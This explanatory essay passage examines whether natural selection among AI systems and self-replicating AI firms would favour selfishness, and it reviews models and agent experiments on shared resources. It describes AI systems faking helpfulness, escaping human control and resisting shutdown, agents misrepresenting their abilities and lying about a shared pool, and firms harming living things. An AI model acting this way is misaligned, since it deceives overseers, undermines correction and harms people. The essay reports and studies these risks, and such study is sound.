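### Domesticated or feral?

Boudry and Friederich dispute that assumption. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that domestic animals meet them too. Breeders have made many dog breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it will act on AI, but then predicts the results of a narrower kind, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

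Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, AI systems are domesticated so far, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition with other models in the wild. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since some people breed dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

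No single breeder controls a market, so competition might still produce AI systems that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that competing airlines and nuclear power companies became safer over time because passengers, regulators and courts punished them for accidents. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. The comparison is encouraging, but it holds only where harm is visible and someone is penalized for it.

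They concede that AI has a wider range of uses, which makes its possible failures harder to list, and that engineers understand it less well. But a wide range of uses also means many kinds of test, and farmers bred useful crops for thousands of years without understanding genes. (They sometimes got poisonous potatoes.)

A more troubling objection is that a capable system might work out which traits its selectors want and fake them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would need selfish aims before it had a reason to pretend, so pretence cannot explain where selfishness comes from. They add that a Darwinian version of the objection would need selfishness to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. The first part of this answer is weaker than the rest of their case, because if a test misses some selfish systems, those systems will multiply even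 if none of them set out to deceive.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour dominance and resistance to being switched off if AI systems had "gone feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for money and computing power. A self-replicating firm that needs nobody's permission to found another would be feral by this definition.

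Even then, they suggest, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to selection. But firms that each planned their own evolution would still compete with one another. The nine herders in the first section all planned ahead and still grazed the pasture almost twice as heavily as was best for the group.

### Machines that make machines

Domestication through a market works only if buyers can recognise the systems they don't want. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies what happens when they can't. In its model, each machine uses electricity to copy itself and to make goods for people. Its software contains one number, h, which is how many copies the machine makes before it starts making goods. Machines last for one round, so an efficient machine makes exactly one copy to replace itself. People decide how much electricity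 each machine gets, but they cannot change its software.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that H machines sharing a fixed supply of electricity make 400H/(100 + H) units of output, where a machine and a good each count as one unit.

| | Machines | Output of each machine | Copies made by each | Goods for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient economy | 100 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Machines make only machines | 300 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

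Suppose that a software error produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 goods. If nobody can tell it from the others, it gets the same electricity, and its line grows by 10% a round. As its descendants multiply, each machine's share of the electricity shrinks, but the lines that put more of their output into copies still grow faster than the rest, until all output goes into making machines.

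If buyers could read the software, prices would solve the problem. In the efficient economy, the electricity for one machine costs as much as one good. If buyers valued the faulty machine's copies at zero, its owner would earn only 0.9, all from its goods. Running the machine would lose money, so the owner would leave it unplugged.

Ely and Szentes were most interested in the case between these two, where buyers see an imprecise measure of how many copies a machine has made. Suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the errors follow a triangular distribution, so large errors are rarer than small ones. An efficient machine can then have any reading up to 1.1, so buyers can safely reject only higher readings. If a machine makes 1.05 copies, its reading is above 1.1 12.5% of the time. If buyers scrap all its copies whenever that happens, it leaves 0.92 copies on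 average and its line dies out. If a machine makes 1.01 copies, its reading is above 1.1 only 0.5% of the time, so it leaves about 1.005 copies on average and its line spreads.

A better gauge would stop the second machine, but not a machine that made an even smaller excess. Ely and Szentes prove that with any imperfection, people get nothing in the only stable outcome.

The proof relies on errors near the gauge's limit being extremely rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would be detected 5% of the time and leave only 0.96 copies on average, so strict buyers could contain it. The theorem also compares resting states without showing how long the economy would take to move between them. In the illustration, the undetected machine would take about 140 rounds to double in number.

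For a self-replicating firm, the closest counterpart to h is the share of its income it spends on founding more firms instead of on its customers or owners. Firms' accounts might show large differences in that share, but probably not small ones.

### A market of twenty agents

Much of this debate has been theoretical, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents evolved under market rules. Each market held 20 agents that ran the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

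An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fine for wrong answers but paid 1 unit for each token (a fragment of text) it wrote. An agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation, and gave the new prompt to a new agent.

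They also ran a neutral version with no money to show what rewriting does without selection. Each round, two randomly chosen agents lost their places, and the parents of the new prompts were also chosen at random. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
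| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The fall from 37% to 10% is the most interesting result, because neither market rewarded wrong answers. The model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, so the market that charged for tokens also selected for agents that were worse at arithmetic. Evolved prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator", while those in the other market told agents to double-check their calculations. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent.

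Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents the payment rules or gave them any feedback, and the agents had no memory, so strategy cannot explain the changes. Prompt rewriting alone cannot explain the fall in accuracy either, because accuracy rose in the neutral version. That rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that some of the improvement under fines may have come from the model's rewriting of prompts. The evidence for selection is therefore stronger in the market where accuracy fell.

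The experiment shows that selection on prompts can quickly change a trait that nobody priced. It provides much less evidence about selfishness or self-replication. The agents did not copy themselves, trade with each other or compete for a limited resource, and the researchers refilled every vacancy, so the population could not collapse. Real customers who could check the sums would stop paying for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten, but Pilgrim and colleagues note that many markets lack such checks.

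In Boudry and Friederich's terms, this was domestication by a careless breeder. Darwin called a similar process "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed just by keeping the animals they like best.

### When would helping people pay?

Natural selection can also favour AI systems that help people. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI units can either spend all their resources on multiplying or give up a fraction c of them to provide a service to humans, which the authors call aligned behaviour. If the service makes people richer and they then support all AI systems equally, the service is a public good, and cheaters that provide nothing outgrow the other units. Aligned behaviour can spread only if people direct some of their support specifically to the units that provide the service.

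One way to sustain alignment is to reward units for their service. Let c be the fraction of a unit's resources that the service uses up, B the value of the reward as a fraction of a unit's normal output, and r the probability that an aligned unit receives the reward minus the probability that another unit does. Full alignment wins if rB ≥ c, a condition much like Hamilton's rule. If the service uses up 10% of a unit's resources and the reward is worth 20% of its normal output, r must be at least 0.5, as when 75% of aligned units and 25% of the others receive the reward.

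Without rewards, helping people can still serve as insurance. Copies of one model share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable them all. If people mainly repair the units that have helped them, a family of models that never helps may grow fastest for years and then disappear after one failure. Let p be the chance of such a failure per cycle and s the accuracy with which people direct their repairs, so that r = 2s − 1. Let q be the family's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. Selection then favours an aligned share of

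p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + q)/r,

or zero if this is negative. With p = 0.05 and c = 0.1, it gives:

| Accuracy of human repairs | Self-repair, relative to human repair | Aligned share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 75% | 0 | 3% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 18% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0 |

The insurance works only if copies can act differently from one another, so that some have helped when a failure comes. If all the copies always acted alike, selection would generally favour either always helping or never helping.

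Both conditions, accurate repairs and dependence on people, can weaken over time. A family of models may do better by investing in its own backups than by helping people. Once protecting itself this way takes fewer resources, the aligned share that selection favours drops abruptly to zero. A growing AI population can also leave too little help for each system if the total amount of human help is fixed. Checking which systems deserve repair takes effort, and people who skip it can benefit from other people's checks.

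Penalties for unhelpful systems have a similar weakness. Suppose helping uses 10% of a unit's resources, only looking helpful uses 15%, escaping human control uses 20%, and inspectors misjudge one unit in ten. Helpful units then grow fastest only if a bad verdict reduces a unit's growth by between 12% and 56%. If the penalty is smaller, openly selfish units grow faster. If it is larger, units that only look helpful do, because the inspectors' mistakes hurt honest units but, in this model, not pretenders. Boudry and Friederich's answer about pretence is incomplete because this can happen without any unit intending to deceive.

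Partial alignment may not be enough for people to survive. In the model, helpful AI activity raises human population growth and selfish activity lowers it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more common. If AI systems cannot recover from failures without people, they cannot drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers fall as human help disappears. If they can recover and grow alone, the outcome may depend on chance. Humans secured lasting growth within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 simulations that began in the same state.

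Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has measured most of the quantities. Their results are still discouraging about self-replicating firms. A firm that can pay for its own repairs and successors has already lost much of the dependence on people that makes helping them worthwhile.

### How firms would differ from organisms

Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, whereas engineers choose many of their changes because they expect them to work, and can replace a whole design at once. The model that rewrote prompts in the arithmetic market had no information about the payment rules, so its changes were more like mutations than a real company's would be. Boudry and Friederich see foresight as a protection against selfish traits, but that depends on what the designers want. Designers who want a firm to multiply will look for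 the same traits that blind selection would favour, and may find them sooner.

Software can also copy itself almost perfectly. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread at different rates but do not mutate, so selection can make some existing types more common than others but has no new types to act on. With exact copying, a firm would also avoid the cheaters that mutation produces in a large bacterial colony. But identical copies share the same faults, which is how whole families fail at once in Lo and Zhao's model.

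Unlike an animal, whose genes do not carry what it learns, an AI agent can write what it has learned into its successor's instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents revised their own instructions while competing for contracts. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. This happened without any agent being replaced, so a harmful trait can develop without natural selection among agents.

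Firms can also copy a rival's methods. Boudry and Friederich argue that such copying mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection. It does weaken selection among firms, but a profitable method can spread from firm to firm even faster than the firm that invented it can spread.

Mergers have no close counterpart in most animals. A firm that buys a rival can keep the rival's software, discard it or combine it with its own, so a lineage can vanish even if it was profitable. If mergers left only one firm, selection between firms would stop, although copies of the software within that firm could still compete for computing power.

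Finally, an owner, unlike a dog breeder, can redesign a whole population at once. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that people cannot change the machines' software. An owner who could change it might reset every machine to make exactly one copy, but would first have to notice that the machines were making too many. If several owners compete, each can reset only its own machines, and an owner who does so loses ground to those who do not.

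The effects of a redesign may also fade if some selfish systems remain. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people stop enforcing good behaviour and no longer favour the systems that help them. Helping reduces growth by 5% per cycle, and a human generation lasts 50 cycles. By the end of that generation, the ratio of fully helpful systems to selfish ones has fallen to about 8% of its starting value.

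## Would competing AI firms ruin the Earth they share?

Competing AI firms could ruin the Earth for living things without ruining it for themselves. Most natural safeguards against overexploitation work because exploiters suffer when their own resource runs out, but machines do not need breathable air, food or a mild climate. Unlike microbes, however, firms can foresee a collapse, sign agreements and submit to law. In experiments, groups of AI agents have preserved a shared resource under some rules and destroyed it under others, but those experiments did not include outsiders who could be harmed.

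### What machines need and what living things need

Self-replicating AI firms that evolved by natural selection would need energy, materials and a way to shed heat. A firm that damaged its own power supply would suffer for it, as an overgrazing herder does. People, animals and crops need breathable air, food, clean water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, most of which machines could do without. Oxygen even harms machines slightly, because it corrodes metal and feeds fires.

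Today's AI companies do need people to build their chips, repair their power lines and buy their services. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, whom Lo and Zhao quote, suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would need human help. But in Lo and Zhao's model, described in the last section, dependence on people favours helping them only if people single out helpful systems for support.

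Extra heat would harm living things more than machines. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts. Suppose firms raised that use by 3% a year with nuclear power, which adds heat to the planet. After about 216 years, the added heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the planet would have to warm by six or seven degrees Celsius to radiate the extra heat, before counting effects such as melting ice. That warming would raise a data centre's cooling bills, but it could kill many crops and animals.

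The usual limits on overexploitation would protect the resources firms need better than those people need. Competition for electricity might ease once it became scarce and expensive. But if firms no longer needed people, a firm that saved money by polluting the air would save just as much after most people had died. A firm that owned a mine would bear the loss when the ore ran out, but it could not keep other firms from polluting the air and would have no reason to try. Other firms would want to stop a rival that overloaded the power grid, but none would profit from stopping one that only harmed crops.

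The nearest biological precedent is the cyanobacteria, which spread while releasing oxygen into a world unused to it. The argument that AI firms might do something similar has several steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

| Step in the argument | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Selection can favour individuals that reduce a resource they share | Evidence from microbes and models |
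| A species can flourish while it harms others | Evidence, though the damage from early oxygen is uncertain |
| Firms that multiply under competition would behave similarly | Analogy, with some support from small experiments on AI agents |
| Firms could run mines, factories and power stations without people | Conjecture |
| No government or agreement would stop them | Conjecture |

### Would copies of one firm act as relatives?

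Kinship might seem to keep copies of an AI firm from ruining a resource they share. Exact copies have all their heritable traits in common, so they count as very close relatives. A hundred subsidiaries copied from one firm would be like the cells of one clone. A trait that made them ruin their common power supply would harm the subsidiaries that carried it.

In Frank's basic model, a group's output as a share of its maximum equals the relatedness among its members, but only if lineages also compete with groups elsewhere. If all its competitors live on the same planet, a lineage can gain by harming its rivals more than itself, as the heaviest grazer does on the single pasture in the first section.

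| Equal lineages on the planet | Output if each does whatever earns it most | Output if lineages spread by outgrowing one another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | Falls towards zero |
| 100 | 1% | Falls towards zero |

The middle column gives the relatedness result. Firms on a single planet would reach the same result if each planned only for its own income. The right-hand column describes firms that evolve according to their success relative to one another.

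Even the conditions in the first row would protect only what the firms need. A single lineage that owned every machine on Earth would have good reason to maintain its power stations, but relatedness would give it no reason to keep the air breathable.

The analogy with relatives also fails if copies earn separate rewards. An ant's loyalty to its colony evolved through long selection among relatives, while a new copy of a firm follows its instructions. If each subsidiary is instructed to maximise its own profit, and that profit determines whether it can found more firms, identical copies may compete as fiercely as unrelated firms.

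Copies can also diverge. Suppose one subsidiary in a thousand has changed so that it takes more than its share and multiplies 5% faster per cycle than the others. Its descendants would outnumber the rest after about 142 cycles. At Lo and Zhao's estimated pace of 25 to 120 cycles per human generation, that would take between one and six human generations.

A parent firm could slow this down by starting every subsidiary from one checked master copy, much as most animals start each generation from a single fertilised egg. Checking software for changes is also far easier than checking bacteria for mutations. But the parent would have to keep control of its subsidiaries, including any that had learned new methods or acquired new owners.

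### Identical agents with a shared resource

Experiments with language models show that identical agents can still ruin a resource they share. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five AI agents fish the same lake or, in other versions, graze a pasture or pollute a river. All five run on the same model, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains.

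The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so the agents can together take 50 tons a month indefinitely. They choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude-3 Opus did so in 46.7%, and eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never did. When the researchers added a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%.

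These were 2024 models, and later ones have often done better. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained for reasoning outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four equal agents shared a pool for 12 rounds, and five of the six models in the main results preserved it in every run. Restraint was easier there because each agent also received a quarter of the value left in the pool. Taking one more unit earned an agent 1 but reduced its share of the remainder by 0.75.

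Altruism does not guarantee good management either. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents that started out altruistic sometimes caught too few fish and starved.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested a resource closer to what AI firms would share. They gave four copies of a model a common energy reserve that refilled by itself. They instructed each copy to keep its own electricity running, and the copies could not communicate. With all three models tested, the copies preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, they drew the reserve down and had less electricity later as a result.

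The agents could have avoided this, for instance by cutting their flexible demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they valued electricity in the next round 95% as much as electricity now. The agents behaved like users who cared much less about the future.

These experiments show that running on the same model does not by itself make agents protect one another's interests. They do not test kin selection, because the agents did not reproduce.

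### One planet and no rival planets

Group selection can favour restraint when restrained groups outgrow the others. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies this idea to firms that employ both people and AI agents, using the Price equation, which divides evolutionary change into two parts:

average fitness × change in the average trait = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups.

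If the whole planet is one group, there is no selection between groups, only competition within the group. Each firm could still count as a group of its own members, and competition between firms might then favour those whose agents cooperate with one another. But such a firm could also use up the planet very efficiently.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which large groups managed a shared resource much worse than small ones. Three language models wrote strategies, some selfish and others meant to serve the group, for a population of 512 simulated users. Users then tended to copy whoever earned more. On a scale from the worst possible total harvest (0%) to the best (100%), the population ended up at 91% when users shared a resource in groups of four and 15% when they shared it in groups of 64.

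Willis and colleagues think group selection is the likely reason. If half the users are restrained, about one in 16 random groups of four will have only restrained users, and these groups do very well. Random groups of 64 almost never have only restrained users.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the single-planet case. In its game, six AI agents each start with 40 units and can pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund falls short of 120, a disaster may destroy whatever the agents kept. Unless the disaster is certain, an agent that pays less than the others can expect to finish richer than they do, whether or not the group reaches the target.

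Huynh and colleagues measured how well five models did in mixed groups, then calculated which models would spread if agents copied the more successful ones. When the population was a single group of six, the model that contributed least did best. With a 90% risk of disaster, the resulting mix of models met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high. By analogy, all the firms on Earth would be in a single group because they share one atmosphere.

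Regions could take the place of rival planets for resources that stay in one place. If the firms in one region drained their groundwater and failed, firms from better-managed regions could replace them. This process would not protect the air, which mixes worldwide.

Having rival planets might not protect any of them either if firms could move between them. In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled competition among colonisers spreading between the stars. Because nothing can travel faster than light, a home world could hardly control a distant frontier, and the fastest-spreading colonisers would dominate that frontier. Selection there would favour colonisers that used up a place's resources to launch more colonists.

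Suppose that stars are 10 light years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light. A careful lineage spends 80 years at each star before moving on, while a hasty one strips it in 10. After 3,000 years, the careful lineage has spread 300 light years and the hasty one has spread 1,000, leaving the damage for whoever comes later. Hanson's argument is theoretical, since nobody has observed such colonisers. But if it is right, a firm that could leave Earth would have less reason to keep the planet usable.

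### What foresight and agreements could change

Unlike a phage, a firm can calculate where a collapse would begin and stop before reaching it. There is some evidence that thinking ahead helps AI agents preserve a shared resource. Piatti and colleagues found that the resource lasted longer when they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Letting the agents talk to each other also reduced overuse by 21%.

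The agents in Huynh and colleagues' game knew the threshold from the start, and many groups reached it. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 98% of games, and groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 always did. But most models contributed about the same amount whether the risk of disaster was 10% or 100%, so their contributions look more like a habit of giving a fair share than a response to danger.

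Their success was also fragile, because Gemini's groups contributed exactly what the target required. When one agent running Qwen3-235B joined five running Gemini, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Firms that shared a planet would need to stay well clear of a threshold.

Foresight also protects a resource only if restraint is worth more to a firm than taking everything now, which is less likely the faster firms can multiply. Suppose restraint earns a firm 1 unit per round indefinitely, starting now, while taking everything earns 5 at once and ruins the resource. If the firm can reinvest its earnings at 5% per round, the steady income is worth 21 units today, so the firm gains more from restraint. At 30% per round, the steady income is worth only 4.3, so the firm gains more by taking everything. This would be true even for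 a single lineage with no rivals.

Contracts could reduce the pressure to compete. Two firms that would each prefer a smaller race for electricity could agree to limit their power stations and pay a fine for exceeding the limit. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that such deals fail when neither side can make a believable commitment. They add that software may have an advantage here, because AI agents might be able to inspect or simulate one another before they agree. Inspection would have to be accurate, though, because competition could favour firms whose cheating was too slight to detect.

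Agents can also make laws. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a fishing simulation in which five agents wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them. The simulation enforced the laws automatically. When the lake could feed everyone, the share of runs in which the community lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75.0%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could no longer feed all five, the share rose only from zero to 2.5%. Adding a reserve of 100 units, which the agents could distribute by law, raised it to 27.5%.

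People have protected at least one planetary commons without competition from other planets. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which has begun to recover. The governments represented people whom the damage would have harmed, relatively few companies made the chemicals, and those companies could develop substitutes. AI firms might submit to similar rules if they needed courts to enforce their contracts and governments controlled those courts.

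### What made human commons last

Elinor Ostrom studied several lasting commons, including the pastures of Törbel, a Swiss village where a rule from 1517 let no villager send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check this fairly easily, and the rule tied the size of each herd to the winter feed its owner had to provide himself.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified several conditions that the lasting cases shared. Some would be easier for AI firms to meet than others:

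| Condition in lasting commons | How AI firms compare |
| --- | --- |
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Hard to maintain if any firm can found another |
| Rules that most of those affected can help to change | Possible among firms, but people might have no say |
| Monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users | Meters and software records could make monitoring cheap, unless firms falsify them |
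| Penalties that begin small and increase | Fines could come first, then loss of electricity or computing power |
| Higher authorities that let users make their own rules | Depends on governments that can still enforce laws |

Ostrom's communities were also small, ranging from 50 to 15,000 people. Their members generally expected to keep the same neighbours, so a reputation for honesty was valuable. A firm that can found a thousand subsidiaries in a week might escape a bad reputation by restarting under another name.

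Ostrom chose cases in which users could seriously harm one another and excluded those in which they could do major harm to outsiders. Her findings are therefore strong evidence that users can protect a resource they depend on, but not that they will protect something only other people need.

### Who would enforce the rules, and for whom?

An enforcer strong enough to restrain every firm could also take whatever it wanted. Borah tested a related danger by giving one of the four agents more power. A "boss" chose how much to take after seeing what the others had taken. A "king" did the same but could take everything left. In another version, the king could also lie to the others about how much the pool contained.

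| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king | With a king who could lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Even in the surviving runs with a king that Borah plots, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share. Borah's kings had no duty to enforce anything, so the experiment shows the danger of unchecked access more than the danger of policing. It still suggests that a model's good record in a group of equals poorly predicts how it would behave with power over others.

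Ostrom's answer was to make monitors accountable to the users. Several firms could inspect one another, or a court that owned no power stations could supervise the inspectors. Both arrangements would need a way to remove an enforcer that broke the rules, which might be impossible if the enforcer controlled the electricity supply.

Accountability to the users would protect the users. Rehm's agents are a small example of voters looking after themselves. They sometimes wrote a law that would remove whichever agent met some condition, then learned from a test run whom it would remove. Agents running Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own proposal 85% of the time when it would remove another agent, but only 3% of the time when it would remove its author. The fish had no vote, and the laws protected them only as food.

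If people had no part in making the rules, they could end up much like the fish, or worse off if the firms had no use for them. Firms that agreed to limit waste heat would weigh the value of more computing against the price of cooling. They might settle on a temperature at which their machines ran well but wheat would not grow, and perfect enforcement would then keep the planet at that temperature. This is conjecture, and firms designed to value human life might choose differently. But competition would work against that value whenever it slowed a firm's growth.

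People would have more dependable influence if they kept control of something the firms could not replace, such as the electricity supply or permission to found a new firm. They would also have to use that control to reward the particular firms that protected living things.
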